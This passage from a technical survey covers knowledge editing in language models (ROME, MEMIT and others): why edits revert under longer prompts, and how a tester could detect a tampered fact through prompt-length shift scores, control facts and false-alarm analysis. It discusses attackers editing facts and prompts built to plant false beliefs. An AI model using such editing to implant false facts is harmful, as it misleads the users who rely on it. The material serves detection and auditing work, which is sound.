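ROME's key-matching formula explains why text before the subject can weaken an edit, but not why the original answer then returns so often. Xie and colleagues traced its return to late attention heads in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They preceded the prompt with a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the original answer repeated several times, or a question that stated the original fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

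The Wikipedia summaries made Llama 3 8B Instruct revert for 55% of ROME's edits and 73% of AlphaEdit's. The researchers had kept only prompts that had already caused a reversion after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these figures don't estimate how often context undoes an edit.

The logit lens can help trace where the original answer came from. It converts a vector from the middle of the model into word probabilities as if the vector had come from the last layer. At the final token of the prompt, feed-forward blocks tended to lower the probability of the original answer, while a few late attention layers raised it sharply. In experiments that transplanted vectors between prompts, removing the output of those attention layers stopped the original answer from overtaking the inserted one.

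The researchers then switched off every head whose own output, read through the logit lens, gave the original answer a probability above 0.1. The table shows the average probabilities of the two answers, in percent, for models edited with ROME.

| Model | Original answer, before and after | Inserted answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 57.2 → 35.6 | 16.5 → 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 57.8 → 36.5 | 11.8 → 17.6 |
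| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 55.7 → 40.0 | 14.0 → 21.4 |

These heads clearly contribute to reversion, but they cannot be the whole cause, because the original answer remained well ahead without them.

The researchers also examined what the heads write. Each head multiplies its input x by an output matrix, and singular value decomposition rewrites the result as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

z = Σ_i λ_i u_i, where λ_i = σ_i v_iᵀx

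The matrix fixes the directions u_i, and the prompt sets only their weights λ_i. In one head of layer 31 in Llama 3, the 5% of directions that most supported the original answer were alone enough to place it among the five most likely words in 63% of cases, compared with 2% for the inserted answer. This comparison somewhat favors the original answer, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on it. Better evidence is that deleting the top 10% of such directions while the model ran lowered the original answer's average probability from 61.4% to 48.6%.

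Because ROME doesn't change these heads, the right context can still lead them to supply the original answer. Some of the effect may be ordinary copying, since all three added texts named or described the original answer. Copying is a harder explanation to apply to an example from CHED, in which an edit made Tim Cook an employee of Amazon. When a question about who was in charge of developing the iPhone came before the prompt "Tim Cook, who works for", the model reverted to Apple, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned Apple. "iPhone" received more attention than any other word in the added question, and Apple became a stronger candidate in the later layers.

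### Articles about the edited subject

Rosati and colleagues studied longer answers. For each edit, they wrote two prompts that each asked for an article covering a list of properties. One article was about the edited subject and the other about a closely related entity. They found this entity by searching Wikidata for something that shared many properties with the subject and was also linked to the original answer. For the Eiffel Tower, it was the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where the tower stands, and the article had to cover the park's city, country, nearby landmarks and restaurants. The model wrote the two articles independently. The researchers prepared 3,867 such pairs from CounterFact and 3,522 from ZsRE.

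Raters scored each pair on nine statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement:

- **Edit consistency (two statements):** the subject's article treats the inserted fact as true, and the related article does not contradict it.
- **Factual consistency (two):** apart from the edit, most of the old facts still hold in each article.
- **Internal consistency (three):** neither article contradicts itself, and they do not contradict each other.
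- **Topicality and naturalness (one each):** the articles stay on topic and sound like human writing.

Eight computer science graduate students rated articles for 12 edits. The articles came from an unedited Llama 2 7B chat model, the same model after a ROME edit, and the researchers, who wrote as if the edit were true. The researchers' articles scored highest. The unedited model scored higher than the edited one on almost everything except edit consistency and topicality.

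To cover more edits, the researchers trained a smaller language model to predict the ratings, first on 7,164 scores from GPT-4 and then on the students' own. They used it to score 300 edits made with each of five methods: fine-tuning, MEND, ROME, MEMIT and IKE. The table gives its average scores for Llama 2 7B chat.

| Statement | No edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's article treats the edit as true | 2.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
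| Related article does not contradict the edit | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Old facts hold in the subject's article | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Old facts hold in the related article | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Subject's article does not contradict itself | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Related article does not contradict itself | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| The articles do not contradict each other | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

ROME and MEMIT carried the inserted fact into the subject's article much better than into the related article. A tester might see one article put the Eiffel Tower in Rome and the other put it beside a park in Paris. A third of the 300 edits corrected errors, so the effect of false edits may be larger than the table's figures indicate. On the CounterFact edits, which were all false, the score for agreement between the articles fell from 6.6 without an edit to 5.0 after ROME and 5.2 after MEMIT.

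The fall in factual consistency is harder to interpret, because some old facts ought to change. If the tower is in Rome, its country should be Italy. Rosati and colleagues call the broader effect "factual drift" and acknowledge that it may sometimes be desirable. MEND largely avoided the drift, scoring 3.4 for consistency with old facts in the subject's article, but it was also less effective at inserting the new fact, scoring 3.1 for edit consistency in the same article.

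Short tests predicted almost none of this. Edit consistency had a rank correlation of 0.10 with success on the original prompt, 0.13 with generalisation and 0.17 with both locality and portability, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relationship. Factual and internal consistency had correlations between −0.08 and 0.05 with the short tests. This may be partly because scores on some short tests vary little. For instance, ROME succeeded on 97% of CounterFact's original prompts with Llama 2.

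The researchers also read the 20 lowest-rated outputs for each method on two models. These show what can go wrong but not how often. After one MEMIT edit, Llama 2's output attributed the iPod Touch to Nintendo and in the next sentence described the iPod as "a portable media player developed by Apple Inc. in 2001". Another MEMIT edit changed the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia. The model's article about him described a cosplayer born in 1985, while its article about the feminist author Benoîte Groult still mentioned Guimard as her friend and fellow writer. A third edit changed Milan's location to Japan, and the article shifted to describing Tokyo.

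A tester could spot the iPod contradiction without knowing which fact had been edited, or even who makes the iPod. But the evidence that edits cause more contradictions is weak, because the students who rated the articles agreed about contradictions only about as much as chance would produce. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.01 on whether two articles contradicted each other and −0.02 on whether an article contradicted itself, compared with 0.55 on edit consistency and 0.34 overall. The instructions may partly explain this. Raters were supposed to ignore the old and new facts when judging whether two articles conflicted, but the example of a conflict had one article placing the tower in Rome and the other in Paris.

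The choice of facts may also have hidden some reversions. Only 18% of the CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B chat replaced an answer that the model could give before the edit. A test on famous facts could show more reversions.

### Letting the model finish its answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that edits look much worse even when a model answers a short question in its own way instead of writing an article. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and used it to edit models to correct their wrong answers. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%, but six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama 2 7B chat.

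GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%), which store edits in added components, lowered the average. Among methods that change the existing weights, restricted fine-tuning (FT-M) scored 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and MEND 33.3%.

Much of the difference came from how researchers usually test edits. One common shortcut, teacher forcing, gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer while it predicts the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the test supplies "Horacio" even if the model would have started with another name. Tests also tend to cut the output to the length of the correct answer, so they ignore any errors the model would make after that point.

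Yang and colleagues removed these aids in controlled comparisons on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. In the table of their results, each row adds one change to the row above. Figures are success rates in percent.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, output cut to length, partial credit | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Add a task instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
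| Let the model generate the answer itself | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Have GPT-4o mini mark it right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Let the answer run until the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Letting the answer run on caused the largest drop for all three methods. In Yang and colleagues' examples, the edited model starts with the correct answer and then goes wrong. It repeats "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times, or answers that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st" and adds that this "ends at noon on April 2nd". A longer answer gives the model more chances to make such mistakes, but they are not reversions to the pre-edit answer. A tester who saw only such repetition would need to know whether the unedited model also repeats itself.

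A longer prompt can lower or raise an edit's measured success. When the researchers cut the output to length and had GPT-4o mini mark it, adding the task instruction lowered ROME's success from 95.4% to 78.3%. When they let the answer run on, the same instruction raised success from 47.8% to 55.6% because it helped the model stop. Added text can weaken an edit while also helping the model stop, and a single success rate combines the two effects.

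Under the realistic conditions, edits still failed more often when the prompt was reworded. With CounterFact's false answers and Llama 3 8B, ROME succeeded on 87.7% of original prompts but 49.1% of paraphrases.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found a similar gap between benchmarks and practice. FT-M scored almost 100% on older datasets with Llama 2 7B, but only around 60% on questions that the researchers had first confirmed the model got wrong. Before any editing, they also tried other versions of these questions, such as multiple choice and yes-or-no, and the models answered some of them correctly despite having failed all the main questions. Even an unedited model's answers can therefore change with the form of a question.

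### Long-form tests from 2026

Much of the long-form work from 2026 instead studies how to insert a whole passage into a model. *AnyEdit++* (2026) and *DynEdit* (2026) both use EditEverything, a benchmark that includes mathematics, code, news and poetry. They score the model's output by its similarity to the inserted text, either in shared word sequences or in meaning. *ManiEdit* (2026) also repeats the question in different words. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) is closer to the articles that Rosati and colleagues requested, since it tests whether a model uses new facts consistently throughout a biography.

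Similarity scores detect reversion poorly, because an article could match the inserted text almost word for word and still put the Eiffel Tower in Paris in its last sentence. Nobody appears to have repeated the paired-article test on a current model and counted how often each answer appears.

Tests with short answers have become stricter. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) adopts free generation from Yang and colleagues because teacher forcing overstates how well edits work. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) searches the generated text for both the inserted and the original answer, as a tester would. But the test generates only as many tokens as the longer of the two answers, so it would miss a model that began with the inserted answer, Rome, and later returned to the original, Paris.

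*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports a case in which a longer prompt strengthens an edit. The researchers edited models by training them to predict the next word of long texts. The edited models often failed to recall facts from late in a text when asked about them directly, but putting the preceding part of the text before the question almost restored the probability of the correct answer. A model edited this way could therefore give its original answer to the question alone and the inserted answer when the preceding text is included, which is the opposite of what happens when context undoes a ROME edit.

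## Building a test from prompts of different lengths

*Has this Fact been Edited?* proposes the length test but leaves its design open. A tester could complete the design with existing methods, most of which researchers built to detect answers that a model has made up. The resulting test would not itself be a published detector.

The tester picks a fact that may have been edited and asks the model for it in many short prompts and many long ones with the same meaning. The tester then reduces each answer to the object it names and measures how much the answers to the short prompts differ from the answers to the long ones. Repeating this with facts that nobody is likely to have edited shows how large a difference is normal.

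### Writing the prompt family

Suppose the candidate fact is the location of the Eiffel Tower, and the model usually answers Rome. A prompt family, meaning a set of prompts that ask for the same fact in different wordings and lengths, might include these:

| Length | Example |
|---|---|
| Short | "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" |
| Medium | "I'm making a list of towers and the cities they stand in. Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" |
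| Long | "I'm making a list of towers and the cities they stand in, and I want to fill in one entry at a time so that I don't mix them up. The list will go on a wall chart with a photograph beside each name, and I have left a space for the answer. Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" |

The extra words all come before the tower's name because, in a model edited with ROME, only earlier text can change the key that triggers the edit. Words between the name and the answer might weaken the edit in another way, so they belong in a separate family of prompts.

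The openings are deliberately bland, to isolate the effect of length. They probably miss more edits than openings about the subject would, because in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, passages about the subject weakened edits far more than unrelated text did. A tester who only wants to find edits could use openings about the tower's history, as long as the comparison facts get openings of the same kind. Both kinds of opening should avoid Rome, Paris and anything closely linked to them.

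Wording can also affect a model's answers. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports tests of five models on 120 tasks, in which changes to vocabulary and word forms tended to raise accuracy even after controlling for length. Other paraphrases of the same prompt made accuracy collapse. To separate the effects of wording and length, the tester can write 40 versions of the core question, keep a random 20 short, and put long openings before the rest. Another 20 versions of medium length would show whether the answers change steadily as the prompts grow. If they change only after one particular opening, its content is a more likely cause than its length.

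### Checking that the prompts mean the same

A language model can write the prompts in seconds, but it may change the question. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) gives an example from research on ambiguous questions. Its method rewrites a question by fixed rules, such as swapping in dictionary synonyms, and treats uncertainty in the answers as a sign of ambiguity. When a language model paraphrased the questions freely instead, the measured uncertainty fell below that of a baseline with no rewriting, and the method's AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.637. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) The paraphrasing model probably resolved the ambiguity as it rewrote the questions.

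"Where is the Eiffel Tower?" has the same weakness, because a city, a district and a country are all correct answers. If a model rewrote it as a longer question asking for the city, the answers to the short and long prompts would differ even without an edit.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) describes the published method most similar to the length test. The method puts a sentence before a question and measures how much the answers change, to judge whether the original answer can be trusted. In one example, the question is which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, and the added sentence is that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. The added sentences must stay on topic, give no hint of the answer and differ from one another.

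They checked each requirement separately. A filter removed sentences that were too similar to earlier ones. A second model, which saw only the added sentence, identified the intended subject area about 96% of the time. Adding the sentences to statistics questions did not consistently raise or lower the number of correct answers from 26 models. This last check would miss a set in which half the sentences helped and half misled. The researchers partly acknowledge this, saying the check doesn't prove that every sentence is neutral.

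With only 40 prompts, a tester can read them all. Another easy check is to send them to an unrelated model. If that model also changes its answer when the prompts are long, the prompts are probably causing the change.

### Reducing each answer to the object it names

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" should count as the same answer. For one of their measures, Baser and colleagues accepted an answer only if it began with the expected name, ignoring case and punctuation. This rule is easy to reproduce but rejects correct answers that use another name or give the expected name later, so they also had a language model judge the answers.

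Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a more general method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They treat two answers as equivalent if each entails (logically implies) the other in the context of the question. The word "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as a reply to "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" it entails "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." They used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment because its decisions agreed well with people's.

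Grouping answers by entailment can separate answers that a person would group together. The researchers asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The method put these in different groups and wrongly scored the model as uncertain. A tester would face the same problem with "Rome" and "Italy", and should decide how to group such answers before seeing any scores. Refusals and answers that name a third city need their own labels.

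For whole articles, the tester can borrow a labelling scheme from Rosati and colleagues. They labelled each article as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards each of several statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris". The labellers agreed with each other much more than the students who had rated the articles did, scoring 0.63 to 0.65 on the same scale. The researchers then trained a small language model on the labels to automate the labelling.

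Under their guidelines, an article contradicts a statement if any part of the article does. An article that placed the tower in Rome at the start and in Paris at the end would therefore contradict both the statement that it is in Rome and the statement that it is in Paris. So would an article that placed it in London. Labelling each sentence separately would distinguish the two articles.

### The shift score

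Let p_short(o) be the share of short prompts that the model answers with the object o, and p_long(o) the same share for long prompts. The shift score is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

shift score = ½ Σ |p_short(o) − p_long(o)|

The sum runs over every object that appears in the answers. The score is 0 if each answer is equally common in both sets, and 1 if the sets share no answers.

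Suppose the model answers Rome to 18 of the 20 short prompts and 9 of the 20 long ones. If the tester puts all other answers in a single category, the score is

½ (|0.90 − 0.45| + |0.10 − 0.55|) = 0.45

Keeping the other answers separate can raise the score but never lower it. If the two remaining short answers were Milan and the eleven remaining long ones were Paris, the score would be ½ (0.45 + 0.10 + 0.55) = 0.55.

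Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if length made no difference. There are 27 Romes among the 40 answers. If someone dealt the answers at random into two sets of 20, the chance that the short set would get exactly 18 Romes is

C(27, 18) × C(13, 2) / C(40, 20) = 0.0027

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the more extreme deals, and those equally lopsided in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.006. The calculation fits this design well because the tester did assign the core questions to the two lengths at random.

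The score alone can mislead, because answers also vary among prompts of the same length. If a model picked at random from 20 equally likely cities, two sets of 20 answers would have an average shift score of 0.51, higher than the 0.45 in the Rome example, even though length had no effect. To measure this variation, the tester can pool the 40 answers, split them randomly into two sets of 20 many times and recompute the score each time. The average of these scores is 0.12 in the Rome example, far below the observed score, whereas for the guessing model it would be about as high as that model's observed score.

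Variation within one length comes partly from the wording and partly from chance. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separate the two with the law of total variance. Suppose the tester only records whether each answer is Rome. Let q_i be the probability of Rome under prompt i, and q̄ the average of these probabilities. Then

q̄(1 − q̄) = average of q_i(1 − q_i) + variance of the q_i

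where the average reflects chance and the variance reflects wording. Nine Romes from 20 long prompts could mean that every long prompt produces Rome 45% of the time, or that nine always do and eleven never do. Only repeated answers to the same prompt can distinguish these cases. If eleven prompts never produced Rome, the tester could look for what they had in common.

However, repeated answers cannot replace different prompts. Fisher's test treats the answers as independent, and five answers to one prompt may not be. If the model never varies its answer to a given prompt, sampling four prompts five times each provides only four pieces of evidence. Cox and colleagues also found that spreading a fixed number of samples over several paraphrases gave a better estimate of when a model was likely to be wrong than sampling one prompt repeatedly.

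### Inconsistent answers can also mean ignorance

Researchers developed most of these methods to detect when a model's answer is a guess. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with two unfinished sentences. A model's training data probably includes a great deal about Lionel Messi, so the model will usually complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer". It has no such basis for completing "John Smith is a", so many professions are about equally likely and the answer may change from one sample to the next.

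SelfCheckGPT takes one main answer from the model and 20 further samples, then scores each sentence of the main answer by how well the samples support it. Its five versions measure support in different ways, including word counts, multiple-choice questions and entailment. The researchers tested them on 238 articles by GPT-3, in which people had marked 73% of the sentences as wrong. Scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, on which random flagging would get 73. A version that prompted a language model to judge whether each sample supported the sentence scored 93.4, and one based on entailment, which needs less computation, scored 92.5. The best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5, so both of these versions beat it on this task using only the model's text.

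Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers are spread across different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to a question and grouped those that entailed each other. They then computed

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the probability of group k. Their main version uses token probabilities, but a text-only version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, sets p_k to the share of samples in the group. The two versions performed similarly. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, the main version identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning.

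Semantic entropy would be a poor substitute for the shift score because it doesn't depend on which answer is common. If the short prompts produced "Rome" 18 times and "Paris" twice, and the long ones produced "Rome" twice and "Paris" 18 times, both sets would have an entropy of 0.33, but the shift score would be 0.80. Entropy is more useful for screening. If the short prompts alone produce many different answers, the model probably has not learned the fact, and a shift on longer prompts is weak evidence of editing.

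Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for errors that change from sample to sample, and they say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. An edit that survives every rewording would look like a well-known fact. Wu and colleagues use a score of 1 minus a normalised distance between the answers with and without the added sentences, much like an inverted shift score. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, this score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.823, compared with 0.792 for agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt and 0.773 for agreement among paraphrases. They attribute this to well-known facts shifting little and poorly known ones shifting a lot. A large shift is therefore already a sign of error in models that nobody has edited, which suggests that an edit that often fails would look like ignorance.

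More recent methods mainly improve how a tester would compare answers. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) checks individual facts in a long text, whereas SelfCheckGPT checks whole sentences, so it could pick out the tower's location from an article. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* scores words by how often they and their close synonyms appear across the samples. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) describes variants of semantic entropy that measure how similar answers are instead of sorting them into separate groups, which might handle "1998" and "1 October 1998" better. None of these changes would help a tester tell whether an inconsistent answer came from an edit or from ignorance.

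### Ranking the candidate against control facts

The p-value of 0.006 is evidence that prompt length affected the answers, but not that the model was edited, because length can also affect answers about unedited facts. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), adding an irrelevant distraction moved the distribution of answers by average total variation distances of 0.047 and 0.072, with wide margins of error. Both are much smaller than 0.45, but some facts may shift much more than the average, and those would cause false alarms.

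The tester therefore needs control facts: comparable facts that nobody is likely to have edited. Each control goes through the same prompts with a different name in place of the Eiffel Tower. The tester then ranks the candidate's score among theirs:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)

Suppose the controls are the locations of 99 other landmarks and 12 of them score 0.45 or more. Then p = (12 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.13, so the candidate is unremarkable even though Fisher's test gave p = 0.006. If none of the controls scored that high, p would be 0.01. With only 19 controls, the lowest possible p would be 0.05. Because every fact is tested with the same prompts, an awkward opening affects the controls as well as the candidate.

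The ranking is only meaningful if the candidate, left unedited, would have behaved like the controls. The controls should share the candidate's relation, here a landmark and its city, because a long opening may affect answers about someone's employer differently. Their subjects should also be about as popular as the candidate's, which the tester could judge by Wikipedia page views, since models tend to answer more consistently about familiar subjects. Matching the controls to the candidate on how consistently the model answers the short prompts would help exclude facts it is guessing at.

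Matching on correctness is harder. An unedited model will place most famous landmarks in the right city, and right answers tend to be steadier than wrong ones. A false answer about the Eiffel Tower could therefore shift more than all 99 controls because it is false. Better controls would be equally famous landmarks that the model also gets wrong, but there may be hardly any. Wrong answers are much easier to find among obscure facts, but many of those answers will shift too, so an edited answer would have to shift unusually far to stand out.

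An edit can also affect the controls. If the Louvre's key resembles the Eiffel Tower's, a ROME edit to the tower might also change answers about the Louvre. This would raise the controls' scores and make the edit harder to detect. Choosing control landmarks outside Paris and Rome should reduce the risk, unless the attacker has edited many landmarks at once.

### Sampling temperature and the number of queries

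Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. The model divides its logits by the temperature before choosing a token, so a low temperature makes the leading answer more dominant. With Rome's leads over Paris from the earlier worked example, and assuming that short prompts trigger the full edit and long ones only part of it, the expected shift scores are:

| Temperature | Long prompts trigger half of the edit | Long prompts trigger a fifth of the edit |
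|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

A low temperature hides a partial weakening of the edit and exaggerates a severe one. A temperature of 2 looks good for detecting small shifts in this two-city example, but a real model would give unlikely answers more often, which would add noise. Farquhar et al. and Manakul et al. both sampled at a temperature of 1, which is a reasonable default. Rosati et al. used 0.9 for most models, after finding that edited models wrote much worse articles when they always chose the most probable token.

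Consistency checks often generate the main answer at a low temperature and the comparison samples at a higher one, as *SAC3* (2023) describes. A length test should use one temperature throughout, because otherwise temperature could cause part of the difference between the short and long answers. If the provider fixes the temperature, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 models when reasoning is on, the tester can still compare facts within that model, but not scores from models with different temperatures.

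At 40 queries per fact, one candidate and 99 controls need 4,000 queries, or 6,000 with the medium prompts. We can reuse the control scores for other landmarks, so each additional landmark needs only 40 more queries. Reusing the prompts also avoids having to write new ones. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) generates new paraphrases for each question, and its six-version test ran 23 to 83 times slower than a single query.

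Twenty prompts per length are probably enough to detect a large shift. Wu and colleagues found that their estimates settled after about 20 samples, though they used 30 to be safe. With SelfCheckGPT, going from 4 samples to 20 raised the correlation with human judgements only from 0.765 to 0.783. Detecting a small shift takes more prompts. If all 20 short prompts produced Rome, no more than 15 of the 20 long ones could produce it for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05. If an edit held for 90% of long prompts, the tester would need about 80 prompts per length for an 80% chance of a p-value that low.

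A tester with many candidate facts could first try a few prompts on each, then run the full test on the facts whose answers shift most. The full test should use new answers, because some of the selected facts will have scored high by luck.

Some methods avoid repeated sampling but don't suit this problem well. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates semantic entropy from hidden states, which text-only access doesn't provide. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a second model to imitate the likely outputs of a closed one, then uses the second model to estimate uncertainty. The second model would probably not reproduce one altered fact unless that fact had come up in its training.

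## False alarms and missed edits

A length test can miss edited facts and raise false alarms about unedited ones. False alarms are the more immediate problem because most of the facts a tester checks will be unedited, and unedited models often change their answers too.

### How often unedited models change their answers

Even the best current models are less consistent than you would expect from their scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 problems that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or putting a list in order. The problems come in families of four close variants, and the researchers collected six answers to each problem. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four problems in a family correctly four times each,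 which takes 16 right answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. When one of the top 12 models made errors in a family, they were usually on only one of the four prompts. An edit that worked under three wordings but failed under a fourth would produce much the same pattern of errors.

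Different models often failed on the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three variants produced 11 wrong answers in total. The researchers had reviewed that family by hand and found nothing ambiguous in it, so a tester who reads every prompt could still miss a bad one.

These figures are not false-alarm rates for factual questions, because the problems test elementary skills more than recall. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes about images, and the researchers kept only problems that at least one earlier model had failed. The variants in a family can also have different correct answers. On text-only families, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% by the strict measure. A tester should use one reasoning-effort setting throughout, because effort greatly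 changed some models' scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a prompt family in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite factual questions, discarded rewrites that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to confirm that each rewrite kept the original meaning. The 13 models they tested always output the most probable token, so any change in the answer came from the wording. A judge marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table gives results for five models, in percent. "Conflict" is the share of questions whose answers received at least two different marks across wordings. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

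| Model | SimpleQA, correct on original wording | SimpleQA, conflict | TruthfulQA, correct on original wording | TruthfulQA, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 | 76.3 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 33.8 | 56.6 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.2 | 35.5 | 65.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5 | 32.9 | 28.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 4.2 | 30.9 | 29.9 |

Average accuracy hides most of this variation. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of SimpleQA's original questions correctly and averaged 37.4% across all wordings, because its gains on some questions nearly cancelled its losses on others.

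The marks are only a rough guide to what a shift score would show, because two different wrong answers count as agreement and an answer and a refusal count as a conflict. Llama 3.1 8B looks steady on SimpleQA mainly because it hardly ever answered, making no attempt at 95% of the questions in a subset. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, since a tester can count the different options a model picks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that when models saw six versions of each question, they picked at least two different options for 15% to 30% of questions on average.

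A wrong answer that becomes right after rewording is especially likely to mislead a tester, because it looks like a reversion. Faghih and colleagues often saw answers change this way. In some cases, a model's score rose by about 30 percentage points when they counted a question as known if any wording produced the right answer. The risk is greatest with obscure facts, which a model may never have learned properly.

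Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering, but neither greater size nor longer reasoning eliminated inconsistency. The study's strongest model, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025. Current models are probably more consistent on facts they know well, but *Humanity's First Exam* gives little reason to expect them to be perfectly consistent.

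### Other reasons for a changed answer

A tester using a chat service sees the output of a whole system, and parts other than the model's weights can change an answer. Many services search the web or a collection of files and add what they find to the prompt. The search depends on the words of the question, so a longer question can bring in different documents. For example, a long question about the Eiffel Tower that mentions hotels might retrieve a page about the half-size replica in Las Vegas, and the model might then answer "Las Vegas" instead of "Paris" even though its weights haven't changed. The tester can turn search off if the service allows it, but may have no way to confirm that nothing else adds text to the prompt.

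The system prompt, which contains the provider's instructions to the model, can also include false or outdated claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way to make such claims much harder to distinguish from edits. The researchers trained a model once, on synthetic documents about many false facts, so that it would treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt like something it had learned in its original training. Whoever controls the prompt could then change what the model treats as true by adding a sentence, without retraining it. On some evaluations the model came close to models trained on documents about the single fact being tested, but on others it fell short.

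Providers sometimes replace the model itself. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their evaluation, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results. A tester who sent all the short prompts before such a switch and all the long ones after it would be comparing two models. Sending the prompts in random order guards against this.

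Honest updates can leave the same traces as malicious edits. If a developer uses MEMIT to record a company's new chief executive, the edit will have MEMIT's usual weaknesses, and some prompts may still produce the old name. Ordinary training might have a similar effect if a model has read ten years of articles about the old chief executive and two months of articles about the new one. Dates can help identify honest updates, because a shift between two answers that were each true at some point suggests an update. A shift to an answer that was never true, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, does not.

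### Why most alarms in a broad search would be false

Suppose a tester checks 10,000 facts, 10 of which somebody has edited. The test flags 80% of edited facts (its recall) and 5% of unedited facts (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 8 of the 10 edited facts and about 500 of the 9,990 unedited ones. Of these roughly 508 alarms, 8 are correct, which is a precision of 1.6%.

More generally, let π be the share of checked facts that somebody has edited, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Then

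precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In the example r/f is 16, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a fact has been edited by 16. The value of an alarm therefore depends heavily on how likely an edit was before the test:

| Chance of an edit before the test | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% |

An alarm that would be almost no evidence of an edit in a search of 10,000 facts can be strong evidence when the tester already had a good reason to suspect that particular fact.

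The tester would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.08%, without losing any recall, for half the alarms in the broad search to be right. Getting a p-value that low by ranking a candidate against control facts requires at least about 1,250 controls, or 50,000 queries at 40 per control. But a threshold that strict would probably lower recall.

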